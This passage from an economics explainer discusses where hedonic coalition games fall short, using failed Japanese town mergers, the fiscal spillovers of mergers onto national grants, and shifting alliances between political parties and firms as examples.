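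This answer does not apply to business partners, who can sign a contract, unless a fixed rule already determines how they divide their income. In Japan, some of the town mergers that failed might have gone ahead if the keener town could have paid its neighbour, since one town usually gains more from a merger than the other.

Weese points out that Japanese prefectures, not municipalities, are responsible for services that greatly affect neighbouring areas, such as waterways and major roads. A town therefore had little reason to care how others merged, except that a merger could take away a possible partner, which a hedonic game already takes into account. But each merger also benefited taxpayers elsewhere by reducing the grants that the national government would eventually have to pay. The towns ignored this saving, so a hedonic game can still describe their choices correctly, but a partition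 that is stable for them may be bad for the country.

This reply does not help with political parties or competing firms. Two parties may be each other's first choice as partners only while their rivals stay divided. If the rivals unite, both may prefer a larger alliance, and a ranking of coalitions alone cannot represent this change in preference.
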